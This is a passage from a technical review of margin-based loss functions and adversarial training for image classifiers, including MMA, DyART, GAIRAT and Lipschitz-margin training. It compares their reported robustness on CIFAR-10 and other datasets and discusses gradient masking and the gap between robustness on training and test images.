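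They tested only FGSM and its iterated version, not DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack or any gradient-free attack, and AutoAttack did not yet exist. One of their MNIST networks did better under white-box attack than the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Because the attacks were weak, this result could reflect gradient masking rather than robustness.

The shortcut in the weight update is a particular concern because it keeps increasing the lead. If the lead becomes very large, the cross-entropy gradient can round to zero, as it would have in Lyu and Li's long MNIST run, and FGSM then has no direction to follow. Adversarial examples from another network avoid this problem, but the ones used here came from a cross-entropy network. They probably transferred better to the cross-entropy network under test, which would also favour the margin loss.

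One comparison is evidence against severe gradient masking on ImageNet. The margin network's accuracy was 44% under the white-box attack and 59% under examples from the cross-entropy network, so the attack was stronger with access to the weights. In the masked network that Tramèr and colleagues studied, examples from another network were the stronger attack. Some of the gain on ImageNet is therefore probably real, but these attacks cannot show how much.

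### Lipschitz-margin training

A loss can replace the slope at the image with an upper bound L on the Lipschitz constant, which limits the slope everywhere. Tsuzuku and colleagues based such a loss on the L2 radius that they could certify as safe, which is the logit margin divided by √2·L. Their method, Lipschitz-margin training, adds √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class before computing the loss, where c is a radius chosen by the user. The true class then has the highest score only if the certified radius exceeds c.

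Suppose L is 10 and c is 0.1, so the handicap is 1.41, and the true class leads its only rival by 1. The cross-entropy loss is 0.31 without the handicap and 0.92 with it. Multiplying the last layer by ten makes L, the lead and the handicap ten times as large. The ordinary loss then falls almost to zero, but the loss with the handicap rises to 4.16. Adversarial training of logistic regression penalises large weights in the same way, but it subtracts the exact effect of the attack from the lead, whereas Lipschitz-margin training subtracts an upper limit on that effect.

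L has to be recomputed as the weights change. Tsuzuku and colleagues multiplied the bounds of successive layers, as usual, and added the bounds of parallel branches whose outputs the network sums. For a linear layer, they fed in a random vector, used backpropagation to find a direction that the layer stretches more, and repeated the step from that direction. One repetition per update is enough because the weights change little between updates. This takes about as much extra computation as adding one image to each batch.

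This calculation includes batch normalisation, which earlier methods ignored. Those methods limited the weights of the other layers, but batch normalisation could cancel the limit by scaling the outputs back up.

On a small convolutional network, the median certified radius was 0.012 after ordinary training and 1.02 after Lipschitz-margin training. For the ordinary network, DeepFool's perturbations had a median length of 0.97, which is an upper bound on its median input margin. The Lipschitz-margin network's median certified radius exceeds this upper bound, so the increase in margin cannot be an artefact of a weak attack. The certified radius was also a much tighter bound after Lipschitz-margin training, with DeepFool's perturbations typically 1.72 times the radius, compared with about 82 times for the ordinary network.

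This result is weaker in the L-infinity norm, where an L2 radius of 1.02 guarantees a radius of only 0.036. Kolter and Wong had used a much slower method on the same architecture and certified an L-infinity radius of 0.1 for more than 94% of images.

The guarantee weakens in larger networks. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a 16-layer wide ResNet on SVHN and attacked it with 100 iterations of the Carlini–Wagner attack, without random restarts. The table gives the network's accuracy at three L2 perturbation sizes. Parseval networks and spectral norm regularisation both limit how much each layer can amplify changes in its input, but neither is designed to enlarge the logit margin.

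| L2 size of the attack | Lipschitz-margin training | Weight decay | Spectral norm regularisation | Parseval network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.38% | 98.31% | 98.27% | 98.30% |
| 0.2 | 86.90% | 72.38% | 73.66% | 71.35% |
| 0.5 | 55.11% | 20.98% | 20.35% | 17.92% |
| 1.0 | 17.69% | 2.02% | 1.39% | 0.94% |

Lipschitz-margin training lowered clean accuracy by about two points and more than doubled accuracy under attacks of size 0.5. However, the median certified radius was only 0.029, so most of this gain is unproven and depends on the strength of the attack. In another experiment with c = 0.1 and slightly different layers, the median radius rose above 0.08, but clean accuracy fell to 86%. With a very large c, the best solution would be a constant function, which is perfectly stable but cannot distinguish between classes.

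Limiting the layers alone gave no clear advantage over weight decay. Tsuzuku and colleagues named two differences that could explain why their method did better. It enlarges the logit margin, and it controls batch normalisation. The experiment changed both at once, so it does not separate their effects.

### Raising the logit margin alone

In *Notes on Margin Training and Margin p-Values for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Kesidis, Miller and Xiang (2019) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a loss that enlarges the logit margin without constraining the slope. For each training image, the loss was the highest wrong score plus a target margin μ, minus the score of the true class. After each round of training, they increased the weight in the loss of any image whose margin was still below μ.

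With a target of either 50 or 150, every training image reached the target in the first round, but many test images fell short and some were misclassified. Clean accuracy was 85.49% with a target of 50 and 85.37% with a target of 150, compared with 86.70% for cross-entropy.

They then built FGSM examples with ε = 0.1 on the cross-entropy network. Accuracy on these examples was 6.0% for that network and 10.1% for both margin-trained networks, and 10.1% is about what random guessing among ten classes would achieve. The attack did not use the margin-trained networks' gradients, which should have made the examples easier for those networks to classify. An attacker with their weights could still use the same examples, so 10.1% is an upper bound on their robust accuracy at ε = 0.1.

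The equal results for the two targets are less informative than they look. In this loss, μ is a constant that determines only when training may stop and does not affect the weight updates. Both runs met their targets in the first round, so they minimised the same function. The budget was also large, about three times the usual 8/255 if the pixels run from 0 to 1, so the test could have missed an improvement at smaller budgets.

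In *A margin-based replacement for cross-entropy loss*, Spratling and Schütt (2025) made a broader comparison, again without controlling the slope. They pointed out that cross-entropy does not always follow the logit margin. With logits of 0.6 for the true class and 0.5, 0 and −0.7 for the others, the prediction is right and the loss is 1.00. If the other logits are instead 0.7, 0 and −3.5, the prediction is wrong, but the loss is 0.98. A network can lower its cross-entropy by pushing down the logit of a class that was already far behind.

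The multi-class hinge loss avoids this but usually gives lower accuracy. Spratling and Schütt attributed the lower accuracy to averaging the penalties. Late in training most penalties are zero, so their average is tiny even if some images are still misclassified. Spratling and Schütt's high error margin loss averages only the penalties that are at least as large as the mean for that image, so the remaining errors still contribute substantially to the loss.

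The experiments covered five datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, with three architectures for each. Clean accuracy with the new loss was on average about one point lower than with cross-entropy. Under AutoAttack, the new loss had a large and consistent advantage in the share of attacked images that the network either classified correctly or rejected for low confidence. This measure differs from robust accuracy, which does not count rejections as successes.

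A network can do well on this measure even if AutoAttack changes the label of every image. The attack is designed only to cause a wrong label, not to make the network confident in it, so many attacked images end up with low confidence. Cross-entropy training pushes confidence towards one on nearly all images, while the hinge penalty is zero once the target is met. Low confidence is therefore a more useful sign of an attack after margin training. This helps with detection, but it does not show that the decision boundary moved away from the images.

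### When the logit margin ranks images correctly

Using low confidence as a warning sign assumes that images with small logit margins are also close to the boundary in pixel space. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, tested this assumption on networks trained to resist attacks. They call a network margin-consistent if, for any two images, the one with the larger logit margin also has the larger input margin. They proved that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every perturbation budget, some threshold on the logit margin separates the vulnerable images from the rest.

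The scaling problem affects comparisons between networks but not comparisons within one network, because multiplying all the logits by ten preserves their order. On CIFAR-10, the logit threshold that caught 95% of the images within 8/255 of the boundary was 1.2 for one network and 11.0 for another, so the same logit margin can correspond to very different pixel distances.

Real networks are only approximately consistent, so Ngnawé and colleagues measured their consistency using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of image pairs that the two margins rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Without ties, a correlation of 0.75 means that the margins agree on 87.5% of pairs.

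They took most of the networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. To estimate input margins, they ran an attack called FAB, which searches for the nearest misclassified point, on all 10,000 test images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. To check the estimates, they calculated the percentage of test images that were correctly classified and had estimated margins above 8/255, then compared it with robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The average difference was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

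The last column of the table gives the share of robust images that a detector wrongly flags if its threshold catches 95% of the vulnerable ones. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 for the L-infinity networks on CIFAR, 0.5 for the L2 networks and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Networks | Rank correlation | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 17 networks | 0.68 to 0.82 | 13% to 33% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, network by Ding and colleagues | 0.28 | 83% |
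| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, network by Xu and colleagues | 0.43 | 83% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 13 networks | 0.74 to 0.85 | 12% to 30% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 10 networks | 0.66 to 0.80 | 6% to 22% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 5 networks | 0.63 to 0.78 | 25% to 36% |

The two exceptions are both networks whose training aimed to enlarge the input margin directly. Such training does not always make the ranking unreliable, since an L2 network by Ding and colleagues had a correlation of 0.66. But the exceptions show that a network can be robust without a reliable ranking. The network by Xu and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 63.89%, while a standard PGD-trained ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.75 but a robust accuracy of only 36.91%. Across all the networks, the strength of the correlation did not depend on robust accuracy.

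A small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee consistency either, because it only limits how large a logit margin can be at a given distance from the boundary. Suppose the logit margin can be at most ten times the input margin. An image 0.02 from the boundary may have a logit margin of 0.2, and an image 0.05 away may have one of 0.1. Both are within the limit, but the image closer to the boundary has the larger logit margin.

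Ngnawé and colleagues suggested that consistency arises when the layers before the last one stretch distances by about the same factor around every image, at least toward the boundary. In support of this, they found that the pixel-space distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example correlated with the distance between the two in the last hidden layer, and that distance correlated with the logit margin.

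In the two exceptional networks, the last hidden layer still contained information about the input margin. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small extra network to predict the margin from that layer, on 5,000 training images whose margins they had estimated with FAB. The correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.57 for one network and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other.

Margin consistency can reduce the computation needed to test robustness. In a consistent network, attacking 500 images was enough to find a logit threshold and estimate robust accuracy on all 10,000 fairly accurately. None of this applies to ordinary networks, where nearly every image is vulnerable at these perturbation budgets. The correlations also compare images within a trained network, so they give no reason to expect that training for a larger logit margin would move the decision boundary.

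### Flagging inputs close to the boundary

A defender can also use the logit margin to reject suspicious inputs. Kesidis and colleagues proposed flagging images whose logit margins are unusually small compared with those of training images in the same class, but they did not report how well this works. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) later derived a threshold from the Lipschitz bound.

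Their argument starts with an unaltered image whose logit margin is q. An attack of L2 size at most ε changes its label, and the new class then leads by q′. The old class was ahead of the new one by at least q and is now behind it by at least q′, so the gap between them has changed by at least q + q′. The Lipschitz bound allows a change of at most √2·L·ε. Therefore

q′ ≤ √2·L·ε − q.

The defender does not know q, but q cannot be negative, so rejecting every input with a logit margin of √2·L·ε or less catches every successful attack within the budget. This rule also rejects every unaltered image with a logit margin that small.

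Zhang and colleagues tested this rule on SortNet, a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. At ε = 0.3 on CIFAR-10, the rule rejected 31.5% of unaltered images, while a detector that flagged images with a certified radius below ε rejected 59.0%. The two rules are algebraically identical, apart from ties, when they use the same constants. The difference must therefore come from how the experimenters computed the radii, so it is not evidence that the new rule is better.

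For ordinary networks, the known values of L are far too large to be useful. Zhang and colleagues instead estimated a local value for each input by running a short attack on it and dividing the change in its logit margin by the distance the attack moved it. Another version of the detector also moves the input to a nearby point with a larger logit margin and uses both points in the estimate.

On an ordinary VGG16 network for CIFAR-10, both versions rejected all the successful attacks in the main tests. At ε = 0.1, about 75% of these rejections also had a formal guarantee, because the local estimate was large enough for the proof to apply. Checking whether the guarantee applies requires the original image, so a defender who sees only the altered image cannot do it.

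An attacker who knows about the detector would look for a wrong label with as large a logit margin as possible. Zhang and colleagues tried this with 100 optimisation steps. None of the attacks got past the detectors on CIFAR-10, and at most 2.8% did on ImageNet.

The main drawback is that the detectors also reject many unaltered images. On the ordinary VGG16, they rejected about 30% of these images at ε = 0.1 and 93% at ε = 0.5. After L2 adversarial training, one version rejected only 32.2% at ε = 0.5 and still caught at least 99% of PGD attacks. These rates are close to Paiton and colleagues' distance measurements on other CIFAR-10 networks, where all 100 test images were within 0.5 of the boundary after ordinary training and 28 were after adversarial training. Such a detector has to reject most images near the boundary, so it is practical at larger values of ε only if training has already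 moved the boundary away from the images.

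## Losses that push the boundary away in pixel space

The linearised margin loss estimates the distance to the decision boundary from the slope at the image, but this estimate can be inaccurate. An alternative is to use an attack to search for the nearest misclassified point and train the network there. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) based max-margin adversarial (MMA) training on this idea in *MMA Training*.

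### Training at the nearest boundary point

The input margin is hard to differentiate with respect to the weights because it is the result of a search. Ding and colleagues proved that training can avoid this problem by lowering the loss at the misclassified point nearest the image. If that point is unique and the update is small enough, the input margin grows. The network now classifies the point correctly, so the boundary has moved beyond it. Points closer to the image were already classified correctly, and a small update keeps them that way.

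Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, derived a formula for the size of the change that also covers the L-infinity norm. For a small update, the margin grows by

(change in the logit margin at the nearest boundary point) / (dual norm of the logit margin's pixel gradient there).

The earlier two-pixel classifier has a score of 0.7, a weight vector of L2 norm 5 and an L2 margin of 0.7/5 = 0.14. Raising the bias by 0.1 lifts the score at the nearest boundary point from 0 to 0.1, so the margin should grow by 0.1/5 = 0.02. Computing the new margin directly confirms this, since 0.8/5 = 0.16. Multiplying the original weights and bias by ten instead leaves the score at that point at zero. Scaling therefore doesn't reduce a loss computed there, but it can reduce a loss on the logit margin of the image itself.

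The wrong class with the highest score can change abruptly, which makes the gradient of that score unstable. Ding and colleagues replaced the highest wrong score with a smooth version, ln Σ exp(z_j), summed over the scores z_j of the wrong classes. The true class's score equals this quantity exactly when the true class has a probability of one half. Above one half, the classifier must predict the true class, so the distance to this soft boundary is never greater than the true margin.

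For each batch, MMA training works as follows:

1. Classify every image. Misclassified images get the ordinary cross-entropy loss.
2. For each correctly classified image, run PGD with a budget equal to the distance recorded for that image on the previous pass.
3. Search along the line from the image through the PGD result for the point where the true class has a probability of one half, and record the new distance.
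4. If the distance is below a cap, d_max, add this boundary point to the batch with the correct label.
5. Update the weights, giving boundary points a weight of two thirds and the unaltered, correctly classified images a weight of one third.

Each image thus has its own budget, which changes with its margin during training. The unaltered images in step 5 help PGD find boundary points. Without them, the loss became so flat around the images that PGD was less effective.

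The theorem assumes that the search finds the nearest point on the boundary, but step 3 only shortens a perturbation whose direction PGD has already set. If the boundary is closer in another direction, the recorded distance is too large and the network trains at the wrong point.

### When a fixed budget enlarges margins

Standard adversarial training uses the same ε for every image and lowers the highest loss within that distance. Ding and colleagues analyzed how this changes one image's margin when the loss is the negative of the logit margin. If ε equals the margin, the highest loss is at the boundary, and lowering it enlarges the margin. If ε is smaller, the network already classifies every perturbed version within ε correctly, and the update raises a lower bound on the margin. The margin may shrink, but it stays above ε.

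If ε is larger than the margin, the point of highest loss is beyond the boundary, and the update raises only an upper bound on the margin, so the margin itself can shrink. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the true class's lead after a change of size r is 1 − 10r, which makes the margin 0.1. If an update changes the lead to 0.5 − 6r, the lead at r = 0.2 improves from −1 to −0.7, but the margin falls to about 0.083.

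On CIFAR-10, PGD training with a fixed budget of 24/255 produced a network with about 10% accuracy at every attack budget tested, which is no better than guessing. When Ding and colleagues instead raised the budget ε from zero to 24/255 over the first 50 epochs, clean accuracy was 58.36% and robust accuracy at 8/255 was 41.13%. The same schedule made almost no difference when the final budget was 8/255.

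They also tracked the L2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. At the end of PGD training with a budget of 2.5, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training with a cap of 3. These shares may include training errors, because misclassified images are assigned a margin of zero. PGD training pushed some margins above 2.5, while others stayed near zero throughout. This fits the theorem, but a budget of 2.5 is five times the usual L2 test budget of 0.5, so the difference between the two methods may be smaller at ordinary budgets.

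### MMA's results on CIFAR-10

The table gives results for white-box attacks under L-infinity perturbations and for attacks transferred from other networks. An image counted as robust only if it withstood all 320 PGD attacks. The number after each network's name is the training budget for PGD and the cap for MMA, in units of 1/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training with separate terms for accuracy and robustness.

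| Training | Clean accuracy | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-8 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 26.63% | 12.33% | 1.56% |
| PGD-16 | 68.86% | 57.99% | 46.09% | 33.64% | 22.73% | 7.01% |
| MMA-12 | 88.59% | 67.96% | 43.42% | 24.07% | 11.45% | 1.43% |
| MMA-20 | 86.56% | 66.92% | 46.89% | 29.83% | 16.55% | 3.25% |
| MMA-32 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 31.49% | 18.91% | 4.77% |
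| TRADES | 84.92% | 70.96% | 52.92% | 33.04% | 18.23% | 3.57% |

MMA was much less sensitive to its main setting, the cap, than PGD training was to its budget. Raising the cap from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered clean accuracy by about four points, while doubling the PGD training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered it by 16 points. MMA-32 was also more robust than PGD-8 at attack budgets of 8/255 and above. It beat TRADES only slightly, and only once the attack budget reached 16/255.

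AutoAttack later lowered these figures. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) reported a robust accuracy of 41.44% for the MMA-32 network at 8/255, down from 47.18%. The accuracy of the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues fell less, from 47.04% to 44.04%, so training with a fixed budget now gave the higher robust accuracy.

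The results of AutoAttack's separate attacks indicate what the original tests had missed. An improved PGD on cross-entropy left MMA's accuracy at 50.12%. A version with a different loss left it at 50.26%, but using that loss to target each of the nine rival classes in turn reduced accuracy to 41.74%. PGD had evidently often moved images toward the wrong rival class, as FGSM did in the two-pixel example. Ding and colleagues had checked for gradient masking with a gradient-free attack on 100 images and found none, but AutoAttack's gradient-free attack was also weak, leaving accuracy at 55.53%.

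About 6% of the test images therefore had a misclassified point within 8/255 that the earlier attacks had not found. MMA's training search also uses PGD on cross-entropy, so it probably overestimated many training margins in the same way. The earlier attacks missed far fewer such points in some other settings. At an L2 budget of 0.5, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of MMA's CIFAR-10 network only from 66.18% to 66.09%, and at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, it lowered the accuracy of MMA's MNIST network from 92.59% to 91.40%.

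### Weighting images by their distance

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduces GAIRAT, which uses the same ε for all images but gives those near the boundary more weight in the loss. The rationale is that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every attacked training image, so training should focus on images whose predicted labels change easily.

GAIRAT does not measure distance in pixels. It runs K steps of PGD on each image and counts the steps, κ, for which the label stays correct. The image's adversarial loss then gets the weight

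(1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))) / 2,

rescaled so that the weights in a batch average one. With λ = 0 and K = 10, the weight before rescaling is almost 1 at κ = 0, 0.5 at κ = 5, and about 0.00005 for an image that withstands all ten steps. Training almost ignores such an image.

On CIFAR-10 with a wide ResNet, GAIRAT raised accuracy against 20-step PGD from 51.96% to 57.81%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.92% to 85.75%. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) changed one line of the attack, multiplying the logits by ten before computing the loss. This lowered GAIRAT's accuracy at the end of training from the 53.76% reported in the original paper to 43.89%. The same change made PGD weaker against an ordinary adversarially trained network. Running PGD for 200 small steps had barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy,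 so adding steps would not have exposed the weakness.

Hitaj and colleagues attributed the result to subtle gradient masking. PGD's sign step doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so scaling the logits can change the step's direction only by changing how much each rival class contributes, apart from rounding effects. Multiplying the logits by ten concentrates the attack on the leading rival. GAIRAT's networks may have resisted PGD partly because the unscaled loss mixed the directions towards many rivals.

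In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, GAIRAT scored 38.16% under AutoAttack at 8/255, 15 points below ordinary adversarial training. A GAIRAT network trained with additional pseudo-labelled images scored 59.64% in the listing of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). However, an earlier network by Carmon and colleagues scored 59.53% using extra unlabelled data without GAIRAT's reweighting, which therefore seems to have added very little.

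*Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) found the same pattern for GAIRAT and for MAIL, which uses logit margins as weights. Both beat standard adversarial training under FGSM and PGD but did much worse under stronger attacks. The paper suggests that they give too little weight to less vulnerable images. An unreliable distance estimate makes this worse, because if PGD fails on an image close to the boundary, κ is high and GAIRAT gives almost no weight to an image that should get a lot.

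### One update, opposite effects

Training may not enlarge every image's margin, even if each margin is estimated accurately, because the same weights determine all of them. For example, if a flat boundary can shift but not rotate, moving it away from an image on one side brings it closer to an image on the other.

Xu and colleagues measured this conflict in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They defined the boundary's speed relative to an image as the rate, given by the formula above, at which the image's L-infinity margin changes during an update. A positive speed means the boundary is moving away. They found the nearest boundary points with FAB, which works much like DeepFool but stays closer to the original image.

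They applied one update of PGD adversarial training at 8/255 to each of two partly trained networks, one with no robustness and one with 42% robust accuracy. The boundary moved towards 28.8% of the correctly classified images with margins below 8/255 in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though these images were in the batch that produced the update. A lower average loss therefore does not guarantee a larger margin for each image, but measuring one update does not establish whether the boundary keeps moving towards the same images throughout training.

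### Minimum and average margin

When margins conflict, a training method has to favour some images over others. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, Wu and Yu (2019) argued that ordinary training favours the image with the smallest margin at the expense of the rest.

For example, suppose one class contains nine typical points at (1, 0) and one unusual point at (0.1, 0.5), and the other class contains the negatives of these ten points. For a linear classifier through the origin with a weight vector w of length 1, the L2 margin of a point x in the first class is w·x, and the point −x in the other class has the same margin.

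| Classifier | w | Typical margin | Unusual margin | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate only | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Largest minimum margin | (0.49, 0.87) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Tilting the boundary away from the unusual point raises the minimum margin almost fivefold but nearly halves the average. Which classifier is more robust depends on the perturbation budget. The original classifier protects 90% of the points at budgets of both 0.3 and 0.7, while the tilted one protects all of them at 0.3 and none at 0.7.

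Wu and Yu observed the same trade-off when they trained a logistic regression to distinguish zeros from ones in MNIST. The classes are linearly separable, and the minimum margin rose towards that of the hard-margin SVM, as the theorem of Soudry and colleagues predicts. But the average margin fell sharply in the early epochs and kept falling after training error reached zero. It also fell on test images. Because the classifier is linear, they could compute every distance exactly, so a weak attack cannot explain the decline.

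The same trade-off may explain part of the fall in average distance that Mickisch and colleagues measured. On CIFAR-10, Wu and Yu again found that the minimum distance rose and the average fell for logistic regression, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. For the two deep networks, they could only estimate the distances, using the steepest slope among random points near each image. They also noted that the minimum and average distances need not conflict on highly symmetric data.

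To raise the average, they added a reward for margins in the last hidden layer, up to a cap, and a penalty that limited how much the earlier layers stretched distances. A convolutional network trained this way on CIFAR-10 had 50.03% accuracy under L2 PGD at a budget of 0.4, compared with 28.89% after standard training and 47.00% after PGD training. Clean accuracy was about 77% with both the new loss and standard training.

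The MNIST results cast doubt on the PGD attack. One convolutional network trained with the new loss had 97.33% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 2, which implies an average margin of at least 1.9, but the estimated average was 1.40. A network trained with only the penalty on stretching had a similar estimated average margin, 1.34, but a robust accuracy of only 26.96%. Either the distance estimates were far too low for the first network or PGD failed on many of its images.

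### Giving priority to small margins

Xu and colleagues designed a loss that depends directly on the input margin and favours images close to the boundary. Their method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), gives an image with margin R the cost

exp(−αR) / α if R is below a threshold r_0, and zero otherwise.

The penalty falls as R grows, and falls fastest when R is small, so enlarging a small margin lowers the total penalty more than enlarging a large margin by the same amount. DyART adds this penalty to the cross-entropy loss on unaltered images after a burn-in of ten epochs with cross-entropy alone. The burn-in is necessary because only correctly classified images have a margin to enlarge.

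FAB normally accounts for the boundary with every rival class at each step, which takes too much computation during training. DyART therefore uses a soft boundary like MMA's, but its adjustable smooth maximum can follow the true boundary more closely. The weight update then follows the margin formula, including the division by the slope at the boundary point. Xu and colleagues criticised MMA for leaving out this slope and treating all boundary points alike.

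Among images with margins below 4/255, DyART reduced the share that the boundary moved toward from 29.2% to 15.3% on the non-robust network from the speed experiment. The exponential in the loss may account for little of this reduction, because with the CIFAR-10 settings of α = 3 and r_0 = 16/255, the loss still falls 83% as fast at the threshold r_0 as at a margin of zero. Most of the selection comes from the threshold, which excludes images that are already far from the boundary.

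Xu and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 using a wide ResNet and AutoAttack. They tuned each method for its accuracy at 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 85.65% | 79.08% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 32.94% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 77.69% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 36.65% | 21.59% |
| MMA | 83.22% | 74.24% | 64.42% | 44.02% | 26.45% | 13.78% |
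| GAIRAT | 86.59% | 76.72% | 64.64% | 38.16% | 19.01% | 7.55% |
| MAIL with TRADES | 83.96% | 77.65% | 69.11% | 50.14% | 31.57% | 16.98% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 79.21% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 35.74% | 20.79% |

MMA was less robust than PGD adversarial training at every budget, including the large ones, where a separate budget for each image should have helped most. DyART improved on PGD training by 1.5 points at 8/255 and by 4.7 points at 16/255, with the same clean accuracy. TRADES was slightly more robust than DyART at the two largest budgets but had lower clean accuracy.

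These gains are modest for a method that has to search for a boundary point for each image. Extra data made a larger difference. Trained with additional images from a generative model, the DyART network that Ngnawé and colleagues later tested had 63.89% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.69% clean accuracy.

### Simple and complex losses compared

In *Does simple trump complex?* (August 2025), Brooks, Davel and Mouton tried to find out which parts of DyART matter. They started with the linearised margin loss of Elsayed and colleagues, applied only to the pixels and the runner-up class, and added components of DyART to it. Every network was a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 with AutoAttack and with APGD-CE, the AutoAttack component that runs an improved PGD on cross-entropy. The table gives the version of each network with the highest accuracy under APGD-CE.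 The weight is the multiplier on the margin term.

| Loss | Clean accuracy | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Linearised margin | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential cost, weight 25 | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential cost, weight 1,000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| With FAB distances | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
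| With FAB distances and soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

Under APGD-CE, the simple loss with an exponential cost and a weight of 1,000 has the highest accuracy, almost 16 points above DyART. But AutoAttack finds an adversarial example for nearly every image on that network, while DyART's accuracy hardly changes. The apparent robustness of all the simple variants was therefore due to gradient masking. This strengthens the suspicion that masking inflated the original results of Elsayed and colleagues, although their best networks also enlarged margins at hidden layers.

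Brooks and colleagues concluded that burn-in and the exponential cost are very beneficial, but their evidence comes from APGD-CE. Even with APGD-CE, the exponential cost gave no improvement at a weight of 25. Accuracy rose only when they increased the weight to 1,000, and they did not try that weight without the exponential cost.

They suspected that DyART does better because its margin gradient is more accurate. This is reasonable, because DyART raises the true class's lead at the nearest boundary point, while the linearised loss raises it only at the image. Measuring the distance more accurately with FAB did not help on its own. But DyART differs from each of the simpler networks in several ways, and no experiment added only the margin gradient.

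DyART does not always avoid masking either. The version that Brooks and colleagues selected for its clean accuracy (84.89%) scored 18.77% under APGD-CE and 0.01% under AutoAttack. They did not train a VGG-16 with ordinary PGD adversarial training, so we cannot tell whether DyART's added complexity is worthwhile on this network.

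## Margins on training images and on test images

A training loss can enlarge margins only around the training images, but an attacker chooses other images. This may not matter on easy data. Mickisch and colleagues measured nearly the same average distances to the decision boundary for training and test images on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and Nar and colleagues reported almost no gap for differential training on planes and horses. The gap is much larger for adversarial training on all of CIFAR-10.

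### The gap on CIFAR-10

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 against PGD. The network correctly classified nearly all the attacked training images but only 47% of the attacked test images, a gap of about 50 percentage points. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%, so it could recognise new photographs, but the decision boundary was much closer to them than to the training images. On MNIST, the same method reached about 90% robust accuracy, with only a small gap between training and test images.

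Schmidt and colleagues proved that for some simple kinds of data, no training procedure can close this gap with the same images, though a better procedure might close it for other data.

### How many examples robust learning needs

Their model has two classes in d dimensions. Examples in one class are a fixed vector θ plus Gaussian noise, and examples in the other are −θ plus noise. The vector θ has length √d, so its typical entry has size 1. The noise in each entry has a standard deviation σ of up to a constant times d^(1/4), which can be much larger than 1.

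One example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. If the weight vector is that example multiplied by its label (+1 or −1), the error on new examples is at most 1% with high probability. Robustness takes more data. For L-infinity budgets ε from d^(−1/4)/4 to 1/4, averaging n labelled examples gives a robust error of at most 1% once n reaches a constant times

ε²√d.

When σ is at the top of its range, every learning algorithm given fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples has an expected robust error of almost one half, about the same as a classifier that always gives the same answer.

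Suppose there are a million dimensions, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 10. A classifier built from one example gives a new example a score of about 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 100,000, so it almost never makes a mistake. But the noise in that example gives the weights a large L1 norm, about 8,000,000, so the L-infinity margin of a typical new example is only 0.12. The training example has a margin of 12.6, about a hundred times as large, because the weights match its noise exactly.

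Averaging 100 examples divides the noise in the weights by ten. The typical margin of a new example rises to 0.86, close to the 1.0 that a classifier with the exact θ would achieve, while the margin of a training example falls to about 1.7. The noise in the weights largely cancels when the classifier scores a new example, but an attacker can choose the sign of each change, as FGSM does, so that every weight, however small, pushes the score toward the wrong class.

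In this model, the most accurate classifier is also robust, so the small margins come entirely from having too few examples. The theorem does not give the number of training images a robust CIFAR-10 classifier would need, because it covers data drawn from two Gaussian distributions, and photographs are not distributed that way.

Schmidt and colleagues' second model may explain why MNIST is easier. In this model, every pixel is either −1 or +1, and each class has a pattern that its examples match slightly more often than chance. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness than for accuracy. A classifier that first rounds every pixel to −1 or +1 doesn't need the extra examples, because rounding removes any perturbation smaller than 1. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and adding a rounding layer to an MNIST network gave close to the best robustness then known at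 ε = 0.1. Wide margins on MNIST are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on photographs.

### Robust overfitting

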